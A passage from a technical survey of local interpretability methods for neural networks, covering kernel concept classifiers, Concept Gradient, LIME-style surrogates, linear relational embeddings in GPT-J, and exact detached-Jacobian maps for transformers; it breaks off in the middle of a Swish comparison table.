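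They compared this classifier with a linear one on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and photographs of birds. Each classifier was trained on 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept and tested on a balanced set of 100. The kernel classifier was substantially more accurate, and the gap was largest in the deeper layers. They plot most of these accuracies but state an average of about 93% for the bird concepts in the second-to-last layer. They attribute the growing gap to deeper layers having fewer dimensions, which makes linear separation harder. That explains why a linear classifier fits its training examples less well, but it explains less about accuracy on new examples, which a perfect training fit doesn't guarantee.

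The density also yields a concept vector for each input, its gradient ∇ρ(h). With the Gaussian kernel κ = exp(−γ²‖h − h′‖²), differentiating gives

∇ρ(h) = (2γ²/N) [Σ κ(h, p)(p − h) − Σ κ(h, q)(q − h)]

Each positive example pulls the vector toward itself and each negative one pushes it away, with most of the influence coming from nearby examples. In the animal layout, the vector at the tigers points along (1, 1), away from the lions and cows, and the vector at the zebras points the opposite way. If κ is instead the plain dot product, the gradient at every h is again the global difference of means (the mean of the positive examples minus the mean of the negative ones), which is zero for the four animals.

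The value of a Gaussian kernel falls very fast with distance. When Crabbé and van der Schaar built the density only from the examples that the support vector classifier retains, the resulting importance scores often vanished because no retained example was near the input. They went back to all the examples and tuned γ over 1,000 trials. The local direction therefore depends on γ as well as on the network.

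They propose ∇ρ(h)·∇f(h) as a replacement for TCAV's sensitivity, but the summary score in their main experiments, TCAR, doesn't use it. TCAR is the share of a class's examples that fall inside the concept's region. They correlated both scores with the true share of each class that has the concept:

| Data | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
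| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

This comparison favours TCAR because it correlates each method's score with how often a concept occurs in a class, which is what TCAR estimates. TCAV estimates whether the concept raises the class score, and a concept can be common in a class without doing so. It would be fairer to compare TCAR with the share of examples that a linear probe labels positive.

The choice of the second-to-last layer also hurts TCAV. The heartbeat network has two classes. If its output is a softmax of weighted sums of that layer's activations, as is usual, the gradient of a class probability has the same direction for every input, though its length varies. Each TCAV score is then 0 or 1 and can't match a proportion in between.

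In their showcase application, Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer among 171,942 patients. They then used concept classifiers with a linear kernel to look for the five grades that doctors assign to tumours, which were not among the network's inputs. The classifiers recognised the grades with 90–100% accuracy on held-out patients, so one global direction was enough for each grade.

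### The gradient of a nonlinear concept model

Schwalbe (2022) reports in *Concept Embedding Analysis* that Zhang and co-authors used masked derivative vectors as local concept vectors in 2018 and compared the angles between them using cosine similarity. Concept Gradient, from Bai's group, goes further by relating the gradient of a concept to the gradient of the output.

Let g be a differentiable model that predicts the concept from an activation, and f the output to explain. The aim is to find how much f changes when g rises by one unit. Infinitely many steps raise g by one unit, and Bai and colleagues choose the shortest, δ = ∇g/‖∇g‖². To first order it changes g by ∇g·δ = 1 and f by ∇f·δ, so

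CG(h) = ∇f(h)·∇g(h) / ‖∇g(h)‖²

If g is linear with weights v, the result is TCAV's sensitivity divided once more by ‖v‖, so the two always have the same sign. For several concepts at once, a pseudo-inverse (a generalised inverse for matrices that have no ordinary one) replaces the division.

If f = 3g and g = h₁·h₂, the gradients at (2, 1) are ∇g = (1, 2) and ∇f = (3, 6), and the formula gives 15/5 = 3, the correct dependence. It gives 3 everywhere except the origin, where ∇g is zero. TCAV fails on this function whichever global vector it uses. If h₁ and h₂ are distributed symmetrically about zero, the sensitivity is positive for half the inputs and negative for the other half, so the TCAV score is 0.5 even though the output is three times the concept.

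The formula goes wrong when the shortest step differs from the step by which the network writes the concept. In the opening section's example, the network wrote the concept along (1, 0), but the probe read it along (1, −1). If the output is f = h₂, which contains only the unrelated property, the concept has no effect on f. The formula still gives (0·1 + 1·(−1))/2 = −0.5, because a step along (1, −1) also lowers the unrelated property. Letting ∇g vary from input to input doesn't fix the error, because each local gradient is still a reading direction.

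In practice, g is a copy of the network with its upper layers retrained to predict concepts. Bai and colleagues unfreeze one layer at a time from the top down until accuracy on held-out images stops improving, then compute both gradients at the layer just below the retrained ones. This makes g a nonlinear probe whose depth depends on held-out accuracy, so ∇g may reflect what the probe has learned instead of what the original network uses.

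Bai and colleagues first tested Concept Gradient on a small network with a known answer. Each of the two concepts was a sine of one input, c₀ = sin(0.54x₀) and c₁ = sin(0.92x₁), and the output was 0.36c₀ + 0.23c₁, so the correct dependences are 0.36 and 0.23 everywhere. Concept Gradient had a mean squared error of 0.0036, while TCAV's was between 0.035 and 0.066, depending on the layer. This is a weak test of varying directions, because each concept depends on a single input and its gradient in input space always points the same way. Only the slope varies, falling for c₁ from 0.92 in the middle of the range to 0.05 at the edges, and TCAV cannot correct for this.

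The larger test used photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes, such as bill shape and eye colour. For each photograph, Bai and colleagues ranked the attributes by their importance to the predicted species. They then measured recall@30, the share of the bird's labelled attributes that ranked in the top 30.

| Network | TCAV | Concept Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
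| ResNet-50 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| VGG16 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

These are each method's best results over the layers tried. The gaps of 25 to 36 percentage points are much larger than the 6% that the paper's introduction claims for the best recall. A random ranking would score about 0.27, since 30 is 27% of 112.

Recall@30 measures whether the important attributes are present in the bird, not whether the classifier relies on them. A ranking by g's predictions might score just as well without involving the classifier at all. This concern is strengthened by what happened when Bai and colleagues computed all 112 dependences jointly, measuring how the output changes when one attribute rises and the other 111 stay fixed. Although this is the usual meaning of a partial derivative, recall fell to 0.31, close to chance.

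The paper's example shows how much the two calculations can differ. Let y = x₀ + x₁, c₀ = x₀ and c₁ = x₀ + 0.1x₁. The concepts' importances are 1 and 1.09 when calculated one at a time, but −9 and 10 when calculated jointly, because y = 10c₁ − 9c₀. The joint values correctly describe y as a combination of the two concepts, but people wouldn't recognise a bird's features from such values. Joint values can also be numerically unstable when many attributes are correlated, so the low recall doesn't prove that the joint calculation misrepresents the classifier.

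### Fitting a line to perturbed inputs

All the methods so far need access to the network's activations, and most of them need its gradients. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, needs only outputs. To explain a score c for one photograph, it divides the photograph into patches and makes many copies with random patches hidden. It runs the network on every copy, gives copies close to the original more weight, and fits a linear model that predicts the score from the list of visible patches. With z_k for the k-th copy and z′_k for its list of ones (visible) and zeros (hidden), the objective is

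minimise over linear models u: Σ_k π(z_k)·(c(z_k) − u(z′_k))² + Ω(u)

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

D is a distance from the original x, σ is the kernel width, and Ω penalises complexity, for instance by allowing only a few nonzero weights. The fitted model's weights are the explanation. LIME usually explains a class score, but c can also be the output of a concept classifier.

The choice of σ can decide the explanation. Suppose that a "wheel" score is 1 if at least one of two wheels is visible and 0 if both are hidden. Hiding or showing each wheel gives four possible copies of the photograph. If D² is the number of hidden wheels and we leave out the complexity penalty, the linear model gives each wheel a weight of u/(1 + u), where u = exp(−1/σ²). For the same photograph, network and four copies, this weight is 0.44 with σ = 2, 0.27 with σ = 1 and 0.02 with σ = 0.5. Hiding one wheel doesn't change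 the score, but hiding both does. A narrow kernel mainly reflects the first fact, and a wider kernel reflects the second more.

The weights also depend on which copies are randomly sampled. The score drops in only one of the four copies, the one with both wheels hidden, so a sample that misses it gives both wheels a weight of zero. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) lists more than a dozen variants of LIME, some of which, such as S-LIME and DLIME, are designed to make the explanation more stable.

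### Surrogates for retinal concepts and for stated reasons

ConceptSMILE (July 2026) applies the same method to concept scores. Mollapour and colleagues scored 40 photographs of the retina for three concepts (lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc), using either MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, or Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model given a fixed prompt. They split each photograph into about seven patches, made 50 copies with random combinations of patches blacked out, and fitted a surrogate to the changes in each concept score.

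The final surrogate is XGBoost, a sum of many small decision trees. It is local but not linear, so it has no weight vector to read as a direction. Comparing it with the linear surrogates indicates how well a linear function describes the response to masking. The table gives R², the share of the variance in the score changes that each surrogate reproduced. The two distances are alternative measures of how much an altered photograph differs from the original, used to set the proximity weights.

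| Surrogate | Distance | MedSAM | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Cosine | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Linear | Wasserstein | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| XGBoost | Cosine | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| XGBoost | Wasserstein | 0.85 | 0.51 |

The linear fits left between a third and two thirds of the variance unexplained. Changing only the distance raised the linear fit for MedSAM from 0.53 to 0.65, as much as switching from a linear model to trees did.

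Trees can partly memorise 50 examples, so the surrogate is better tested on copies that weren't used to fit it. In a separate experiment on one photograph with altered contrast and simulated blinks, the R² on held-out copies was occasionally negative for the optic disc, meaning that the surrogate did worse than always predicting the mean. Sampling was hardly necessary, because seven patches allow only 127 different copies if at least one patch stays visible. Running all of them on all 40 photographs would have taken about 5,000 evaluations instead of 2,000 and removed the randomness of the draw.

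*LAMP* (Chen, Ko and colleagues, AISTATS 2026) fits a linear model to the weights that a language model gives to the factors behind its own decision. The method first prompts the language model to classify a text and list these factors with their weights. For a film review, they might be "praise for the acting, 0.6" and "complaints about the plot, 0.3". LAMP then multiplies the weights by random numbers near one, prompts the model again with the altered weights, and records its new probability. Ordinary least squares on these answers gives one coefficient per factor. LAMP has no proximity kernel, and the size of the random changes determines how local the fit is.

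The coefficients describe how the model responds to weights in a prompt, not its activations, and the stated factors may not be the ones that produced the original classification. The model might also simply add up the weights it is given, which would produce an excellent linear fit even if it doesn't classify ordinary text that way. Chen and colleagues address this by rewriting the original text to reflect the changed factors. They report that the linear model predicted the probabilities for the rewritten texts with lower error than word-level methods. This is better evidence than the quality of the fit, but it still concerns only the model's outputs.

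### When a gradient and a sampled fit disagree

If the perturbations are Gaussian noise with the same variance in every entry, and there are enough of them, the slope of the best linear fit equals the average gradient over the perturbed points, by Stein's lemma. Adding a Gaussian proximity kernel only makes the cloud of points narrower. The sampled fit therefore agrees with the gradient at the input if the gradient is nearly constant across the cloud, or if its variations cancel out.

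Small ripples in the classifier's score are enough to make the gradient and a linear fit to sampled points disagree. For example, the score c(h) = h + 0.2·sin(20h) has a gradient of −3 at h = 0.157. A line fitted to points sampled around that input has a slope of −2.9 if the standard deviation of the samples is 0.01, but +0.46 if it is 0.1. The gradient is accurate for a tiny step, but a step of +0.3 raises the score by 0.36, where the gradient predicts a fall of 0.9. The wider fit predicts a rise of 0.14, which is too small but has the right sign.

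Saturation causes a similar disagreement. When a classifier gives a concept a probability near 1, its score is nearly flat around the input, so the gradient is close to zero even if removing the evidence would bring the score down completely. A sampled fit captures the drop if some of its perturbations are large enough to cause it, as in the example of the two wheels.

Hiding a patch is a large step in one direction only, and it can produce a picture unlike anything in the training data. Mollapour and colleagues acknowledge that black patches on a retina may not correspond to any plausible eye. Part of the fitted weight may therefore reflect the network's response to black shapes, which the gradient at the intact photograph doesn't include. With a sparsity penalty, the fit may also keep only one of two patches that carry the same information, while the gradient can be equally large for both.

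A sampled fit can also be inaccurate. Fitting an unpenalised linear model with an offset to a Llama-2-7B activation, which has 4,096 entries, requires at least 4,097 samples, whereas one backward pass gives the whole gradient. This is a good reason to perturb seven patches or a handful of factors instead. Noise in the outputs also causes error in the slope, and halving the size of the perturbations doubles that error for the same amount of noise. A very local fit may therefore be mostly noise for a language model whose probabilities vary between runs.

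Repeating the fit at several widths helps distinguish these causes. If the slopes approach the gradient as the perturbations shrink, the original gap came from curvature, and the width at which the slopes begin to differ from the gradient shows how far from the input the gradient remains a good approximation. If the slopes scatter instead, the fit needs more samples. Hidden patches have no width to reduce, but a researcher can darken a patch by 10% instead of blacking it out and compare the change in the score with the change that the gradient predicts.

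## Reading facts from a language model through its local derivatives

A gradient describes how a single score responds to small changes in an activation. But when a language model completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", its output is a vector, which it converts into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The derivative of one vector with respect to another is a Jacobian, a matrix whose rows are the gradients of the separate output entries. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) used Jacobians to approximate how a model gets from a subject (Miles Davis) to an object (trumpet) under a relation (plays the instrument). They call this approximation a linear relational embedding (LRE), after a 2001 scheme in which Paccanaro and Hinton represented each relation as a matrix.

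### From one musician to all of them

The main model was GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters and activations of 4,096 entries. Let s be the activation at the last token of "Miles Davis" in an intermediate layer. Let o be the last-layer activation from which GPT-J predicts the next word. Everything that the model computes in between, for a prompt c that expresses the relation, is a function o = F(s, c). Around one subject s₀, the first-order Taylor approximation of this function is

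F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + J·(s − s₀) = J·s + b, where b = F(s₀, c) − J·s₀

J is the Jacobian at s₀ and contains 4,096 × 4,096, or 16.8 million, derivatives. So far the explanation is local to Miles Davis.

Hernandez and colleagues then repeat the calculation for eight subjects of the same relation, such as the tuba player Carol Jantsch, and average the results:

W = (1/8)·Σ J_i

b = (1/8)·Σ [F(s_i, c_i) − J_i·s_i]

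LRE(s) = β·W·s + b

Each of the eight prompts begins with the other seven facts as worked examples, which makes GPT-J more likely to continue with an instrument than with some other word.

Averaging the eight local derivatives gives one map for the whole relation, with the same W and b for every musician. An LRE is therefore local only in how it is computed. It works to the extent that the Jacobians of different musicians are similar.

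The factor β corrects slopes that are too shallow. Along the straight line between two athletes' activations, GPT-J's output changed on average 2.5 times as fast as W predicted. For countries and their capitals, it changed 4.2 times as fast. Hernandez and colleagues attribute this to layer normalisation, which rescales activations and so discards changes in their length. Saturation, which the previous section described for concept classifiers, could have the same effect. The curve tanh(2s) has a slope of only 0.14 at s = −1 and at s = 1, but its average slope between these points is 0.96. If GPT-J's output is saturated at "trumpet" for one musician and at "guitar" for another, the derivatives at both will understate the change between them.

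The paper sets β to 2.25 for GPT-J. In the published formula, β multiplies W·s but not the matching term in b, so even with a single example the map no longer returns F(s₀) at s₀. β is an empirical correction to the Taylor approximation, and it greatly affects the results.

### Which facts the map recovers

The test set has 47 relations and over 10,000 facts. The relations cover people and places, common knowledge (the colour of a banana), word forms, and biases such as the gender that a model associates with an occupation. Hernandez and colleagues kept only the facts that GPT-J completes correctly and ran 24 trials per relation, each with a new random set of examples. They then measured how often the LRE and GPT-J had the same most probable token. They call this share "faithfulness", but "agreement" is a safer word because the measure compares outputs and does not test the computation behind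 them.

The table gives a selection of the results. The last column belongs to the editing test described further below.

| Relation | Distinct answers | Agreement | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative of an adjective | 57 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Capital of a country | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Sport of an athlete | 5 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Instrument of a musician | 6 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Headquarters of a company | 163 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
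| Father of a person | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| CEO of a company | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

Agreement averaged 59% and exceeded 60% for 22 of the 46 relations with a reported GPT-J score. With β = 1, the plain Taylor approximation, the average was 43%. The pattern across relations was similar in GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B.

The LRE fails most clearly on company CEOs. GPT-J names the right CEO for dozens of companies, but the LRE almost never does, whichever layer or examples one uses. The relations it does worst on tend to have names of people or companies as answers. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that there are too many such names for the model to encode linearly at a single layer, and that it retrieves them nonlinearly. That's plausible, but a linear map constructed another way might still work where the LRE fails.

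High agreement can also overstate how well an LRE captures a relation. With β = 0, the map ignores the subject and always outputs the same token, yet it still agrees with GPT-J 17% of the time. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) warns that agreement can be inflated when a model and its affine map both often give the same default answer. In addition, only the first token of an answer counts. The 69 universities in the dataset have only 37 different first tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary, because so many names start with "University". An LRE can therefore score well without distinguishing between universities that share a first token.

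Even so, the maps can recover facts that are missing from a model's output. In each prompt, Hernandez and colleagues stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then asked GPT-J for the capital again. GPT-J ranked the true answer first on 2% of 11,891 such prompts. Applying the relation's LRE to the activation at the last mention of the subject ("England") ranked it first on 54%.

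### Eight Jacobians against eight data points

Do the derivatives add anything to an ordinary linear fit? Hernandez and colleagues compared the LRE with four simpler maps:

- decoding s directly, as if the remaining layers did nothing
- adding a constant vector to s, the average of o − s
- applying the LRE method to the subject's input embedding, before any layer has processed it
- fitting a linear regression from s to o on eight examples

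The LRE had the highest agreement in all four relation categories. The weak results of the first two baselines suggest that the map needs both W and b. Those of the third suggest that the early layers add facts to the subject's activation, so the word's identity alone isn't enough.

The regression is the most relevant comparison because it is a global linear probe trained on very little data. Both methods use the same number of subjects, but the regression gets less information from them. It has to estimate 16.8 million weights from eight pairs of activations, which supply 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 output values. It can only learn how the output changes along the seven directions in which the eight subjects differ. If a new guitarist differs from them in some other direction, a standard least-squares fit ignores the difference. Each Jacobian contains the output's response to a small change in each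 of the 4,096 input directions, so eight Jacobians contain 134 million values.

Agreement mostly levels off after about five examples, so differentiating the model is a better choice than fitting a regression when only a handful of facts are available for a relation. It does not save computation, because a full Jacobian takes 4,096 backward passes through the network.

The comparison does not test a probe trained on thousands of examples. The largest relation in the dataset has only 994 subjects, and an unpenalised fit to activations of this size needs 4,097 examples. With enough data, a regression might well outperform the LRE. It would learn the steep change between "trumpet" and "guitar" from the examples of musicians, without needing β to correct a slope measured where the curve is flat.

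Later work gives some evidence on how the methods compare with more examples. *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (Chanin, Hunter and Camburu, 2023) turns LREs into concept vectors. To get a vector for "located in France", it multiplies the output activation for "France" by an approximate inverse of W. The paper computes each LRE from 20 examples and compares the vectors with linear support vector machines trained on half of the dataset. In Llama-2-7B, the LRE vectors picked the right answer 81% of the time and the trained classifiers 73%.

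Most of that gap comes from changes to the method. Chanin and colleagues took the object's activation from an earlier layer and averaged it over all the tokens of the answer. When they used the last layer and first token, as in the original LRE, accuracy was 74%, about the same as the classifiers'. The gap also depends on how accuracy is averaged across relations. In the figures above, a relation with 20 facts counts as much as one with 900. If every fact counts equally, the lead shrinks from 8 percentage points to about 3 in Llama-2-7B, and from 6 to less than 1 in GPT-J. This is consistent with the trained classifiers catching up where they have more examples, although large relations may differ from small ones in other ways too.

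Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained affine probes on 80% of each relation's subjects and tested them on the rest. The probes predict the answer's vocabulary vector directly from the subject's activation. On facts taken from Wikipedia and Wikidata, they ranked the correct first token highest 53–55% of the time in three models, while always guessing the most common answer would have scored 14–18%. So a trained linear map can recover many facts. However, Ravfogel and colleagues didn't compute LREs on the same facts, and their results for pretrained models are correlational. Nobody in this line of work has yet directly compared derivatives with a large regression.

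### Turning a trumpeter into a guitarist

An LRE might agree with GPT-J while relying on information that the model doesn't use. To test this, Hernandez and colleagues inverted the map and edited the subject. GPT-J associates Cat Stevens with the guitar, so they took the output activation o′ from a prompt about him and calculated the change to Miles Davis's activation that should produce it:

Δs = W†·(o′ − o)

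W† is an approximate inverse of W. Δs was added to the activation for Miles Davis, and the model then finished its computation. The edit counted as a success if "guitar" became the most probable next token.

An exact inverse of W works badly. Any matrix can be broken down into independent channels, each of which takes one direction of the input, multiplies it by a gain, and sends it to one direction of the output. Suppose W has one channel with a gain of 10 and another with a gain of 0.01, and we want to change their outputs by 1 and 0.1. The inverse gives a step of 0.1 in the first channel and 10 in the second, so the edit is almost entirely a large push along a direction that barely affects the output. The low-rank inverse keeps only the strongest channels. The best number of channels ranged from 17 to 243 across relations and was 198 for instruments.

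The edits succeeded 81% of the time on average. For the relations and layers that Hernandez and colleagues plotted, they worked about as well as replacing Miles Davis's activation with Cat Stevens's. Edits also tended to succeed more often for relations with high agreement, with a correlation of 0.84. That correlation is inflated because the researchers chose β to make the two scores match as closely as possible, and chose the layer and rank to make the edits succeed. With β = 1, the correlation was 0.58.

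Edits succeed much more often than the map agrees with the model. One reason is that the edit takes o′ from the model itself, so W only has to be accurate for the difference between two outputs. Another reason is that the edit takes a longer step than the map implies. Inverting β·W would divide the step by β, but Hernandez et al. left β out, which makes the step 2.25 times as long.

W also has an advantage over a trained probe in this kind of test. A probe can find a direction that the network ignores, as in the birth-year experiment on Llama-2-7B. W consists of derivatives of the output that the test measures, so if the Jacobians at the eight examples resemble the one at Miles Davis, a small step along W must change that output. The high success rate is good evidence that the Jacobians are similar, and that the similarity holds over steps large enough to change the answer.

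The score is weaker evidence that the edit changes *only* the instrument, because it doesn't measure whether Miles Davis's birthplace or nationality has also changed. Replacing his whole activation with Cat Stevens's would change everything about him and still count as a perfect edit.

### Word endings and shared properties

An LRE has two parts: W·s, which depends on the subject, and the offset b, which is the same for every subject. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, tested how well W·s matches a model's output without b. They used the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. On 14 relations between word forms, such as singular and plural, W·s matched GPT-J's output 90% of the time and the full LRE matched it 95% of the time. On the other relations, W·s matched it 40% of the time and the full LRE 61%.

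The contrast also appeared in other languages. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, W·s agreed with Llama-7B 56% of the time and the full LRE 68%. For the colours of things, the scores were 19% and 70%, and adding b to the subject's activation without using W scored 45%. Perhaps the offset matters more for colours because most things share a few colours, so favouring colour words can get many answers right, whereas every noun has its own plural. Xia and Kalita did not run a causal test.

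*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the map for one relation works only for that relation by applying each map to the subjects of every other relation. The maps for the gender associated with a personal characteristic, with a university degree and with an occupation were interchangeable, with about 65% accuracy in any combination. Maps whose answers are countries also worked on each other's subjects, whether those were landmarks or languages. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as "country" or "gender", rather than specific relations.

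Some of the overlap is superficial. The map for the first letter of a word also worked on superlatives, probably because "brightest" often begins with the same token as "bright". Christ and colleagues also trained their maps on correct answers instead of deriving them from Jacobians, and they compared the maps' outputs with the correct answers rather than with the model's outputs. Their conclusion may therefore not fully apply to LREs.

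This overlap helps explain why the maps can be compressed so much. Stored separately, the 47 matrices for GPT-J have 788 million entries. A trained network of small shared tensors, with under a million parameters, was more accurate than the eight-example LREs, which averaged 41%. However, this comparison includes facts from the network's training data. The same kind of network could also generate maps for relations outside its training set, but for ordinary facts this worked only when the training set included a very similar relation. For additions and subtractions such as "number plus 6", where the relations form a regular series, it reached 96% accuracy on relations left out of training.

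### Predicting agreement without the relation

If a map extracts whatever property its subjects carry, the success of an LRE may depend more on the subjects than on the relation. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues made this argument in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (October 2026). They compute Jacobians for a neutral prompt, such as "Miles Davis is known for", and average them over other subjects of the same type, in this case other people. Applying the average to a subject's activation ranks the whole vocabulary. They call this an entity lens, and it adapts the Jacobian lens, which averages over general text. For each relation, they then check how high the model's answers rank.

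Across 28 relations in the open model OLMo-3-7B, the lens score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with LRE agreement, even though the lens doesn't use the relation's prompt or any of its answers. For example, capitals rank high in what a country evokes and their LREs work, while fathers rank low in what a person evokes and their LREs fail. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that linear decodability depends largely on what the subject's activation already makes prominent.

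The lens doesn't use the relation, but the score does require the model's answers to the relation's questions, because it records the rank of those tokens. The correlation also varies a good deal between models. In GPT-J, the model behind the original LRE results, it was only 0.43, and decoding the subject's activation directly did slightly better. In Qwen3 8B, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.73 depending on the wording of the neutral prompt. With only 28 data points, the correlation is sensitive to individual relations. Two relations have years as answers, and OLMo's tokeniser splits off the space before a year, so the LRE and the model at first agreed perfectly on these by both predicting a space. Without a correction for this, the overall correlation would have been 0.42.

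The explanation is even weaker for individual facts. If prominence were the full explanation, the LRE should work best within a relation for the subjects whose answers are most prominent, but the median correlation within relations was only 0.24. Rohweder and colleagues attribute the low correlation to ambiguous names and uninformative first tokens. For example, the lens for the actor Barry Sobel gave associations that fit the rabbi Henry Sobel. These problems are real, but nobody has shown that fixing them raises the correlation.

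A second experiment tests more directly what an LRE captures. Rohweder and colleagues kept the offset of one relation but replaced its W with the W of another relation that has the same subjects. One pair of relations was a country's capital and its largest city, using 22 countries where the two differ. The other was an athlete's sport and position. The table shows the number of correct answers.

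| Offset from | Subjects | Its own W | W of the paired relation | W from "is known for" | No W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

A W derived from questions about largest cities is as good at finding capitals as one derived from questions about capitals. So the offset must be selecting the capital, even though it is the same for every country. Suppose that the subject term for the United States gives Washington and New York 5 points each and Ottawa 1, and that the offset gives every capital 2 points. Washington then has the highest total, 7, compared with 5 for New York and 3 for Ottawa. Adding the two parts identifies Washington as the capital of the United States, although neither part does so alone.

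This undermines the strong interpretation of the original result, that W describes how GPT-J computes a particular relation. For facts about countries and athletes, W seems mostly to carry over information associated with the subject, while the offset b determines the kind of answer. The high success rate of the edits doesn't counter this objection, because b cancels out of the difference o′ − o. The editing test therefore uses only W, which Rohweder and colleagues could swap between relations.

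But W isn't completely generic either. A W from another question about cities works, but one from a prompt about currencies cut the number of correct capitals from 12 to 6. This fits the view of Christ's group that the maps capture broad properties. Word forms are probably an exception to this account. Xia and Kalita got 90% agreement on them without an offset, so W itself must carry the difference between "cat" and "cats". Rohweder's group left such relations out because "is known for" makes little sense after a verb or an adjective.

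The swaps also rest on few cases, and the researchers chose β after looking at an earlier version of the experiment with some of the same subjects. The father and mother relations would make a much harder test because they share 748 subjects and both have people's names as answers, so the kind of answer couldn't reveal the relation. But the LRE for each relation agrees with the model only about 7% of the time, which leaves almost no correct answers for a swap to preserve or destroy.

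## Exact linear maps for a single input

An LRE is an approximation, and it needs its offset b to give the right output even for the subject whose Jacobian it uses. For many networks, we can instead write the output for one input exactly as a matrix times that input, with no offset. This lets us divide the whole output among the parts of the input. But the same matrix may be wrong for every other input, even very close ones.

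### Networks of switches

The easiest case is a network whose only nonlinear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With one hidden layer, the output is

y = W₂·ReLU(W₁·x + b₁) + b₂

For a given input, each hidden unit is either on or off. Let D(x) be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Then

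y = W₂·D(x)·W₁·x + W₂·D(x)·b₁ + b₂

D(x) changes only when a unit switches, so between switches the network does exactly two things: it multiplies the input by a fixed matrix, the Jacobian J(x), and adds a fixed offset. Further layers multiply in more matrices of the same kind. Such a network is *piecewise linear*, meaning its input space splits into flat-sided regions, each with its own matrix. If the network has no bias terms (the b's), the offset disappears and y = J(x)·x.

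For example, let y = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂). At (1, 2), the first unit is off and the second is on, so y = x₁ + x₂ = 3. This formula is exact wherever x₂ > x₁ and x₁ + x₂ > 0, including at (1.1, 2). At (3, 1), both units are on, so y = 3x₁ − x₂ = 8, whereas the first formula would give 4.

For a ReLU network, a local linear explanation is exact within a region around the input. In a large network that region can be tiny, because a small change to the input may switch any one of many thousands of units on or off.

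### Holding parts of a transformer constant

Most current language models aren't piecewise linear, because they use smooth functions instead of ReLU and also contain normalisation and attention. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) still obtains an exact matrix for a single input. The method extends 2019 work by Mohan and colleagues, who used the Jacobians of ReLU networks without biases to study how those networks remove noise from images.

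Golden starts by writing each nonlinear step in these models as A(x)·x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input. Computing A at the actual input x* and then holding it constant makes the step linear. These models have three kinds of nonlinear step.

Normalisation divides an activation by a measure of its size. Golden keeps the divisor at the value it had for x* and lets only the numerator vary.

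Attention lets each token collect information from earlier ones. The model computes a *value* vector for each earlier token and adds these vectors up with weights that depend on how well the tokens match. The values are linear in the activations, but the weights aren't, so Golden holds the weights constant.

Gated activation functions multiply two quantities that the model computes from the same input. The simplest is Swish, x·σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid, and here Golden holds σ(x) constant. Llama 3 uses SwiGLU, which Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, an earlier version of the paper, writes as

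SwiGLU(x) = Swish(W·x) ⊗ (Z·x)

where ⊗ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Golden holds the first factor constant and lets Z·x vary.

In the software library PyTorch, an operation called "detach" marks a quantity as a constant for the purpose of differentiation. It leaves the model's output unchanged and affects only the derivatives. Golden therefore calls the resulting matrices the *detached Jacobian*, J⁺. There is one matrix for each input token, and together they give

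y* = Σ_i J⁺_i(x*)·x*_i

where x*_i is the vector with which token i enters the model and y* is the final activation, from which the model predicts the next token. In Llama 3.2 3B each matrix has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, or 9.4 million, and all of them depend on the whole prompt. Computing them for a prompt of eight tokens took about ten seconds.

The formula reproduces the output because every remaining operation is linear. Each one either multiplies by a fixed matrix or adds two results, and the models' linear layers have no bias terms that would add an offset.

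Golden checked this on Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, and also demonstrated it on Phi 4, Ministral, OLMo 2 and a distilled DeepSeek model. In double precision, the error was less than 10⁻¹³ of the length of the output vector. The earlier version of the paper reports errors of about 10⁻⁶ in single precision and 10⁻³ in half precision, and includes a compressed Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The error shrinks as the precision of the arithmetic increases, as expected of rounding error. Multiplying the input by the ordinary Jacobian, without an offset, gave a result far from the output.

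These tiny errors show that the code is correct, but they are not a discovery about language models. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it would also hold for a model with random weights.

### Exact at a point and wrong beside it

Swish is simple enough to compare the detached map with the derivative by hand. At x = 1, σ(x) is 0.731, so the function's value is 0.731 and the held-constant map is 0.731·x. The true derivative has a second term, because σ also changes with x:

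σ(x) + x·σ(x)·(1 − σ(x)) = 0.731 + 0.197 = 0.928

| | At x = 1 | At x = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| True value of x·σ(x) | 0.731 | 0.825 |
| Held-constant map, 0.731·x | 0.731 | 0.804 |
| Taylor approximation, 0.731 + 0.928·(x − 1) | 0.731 | 0.824 |
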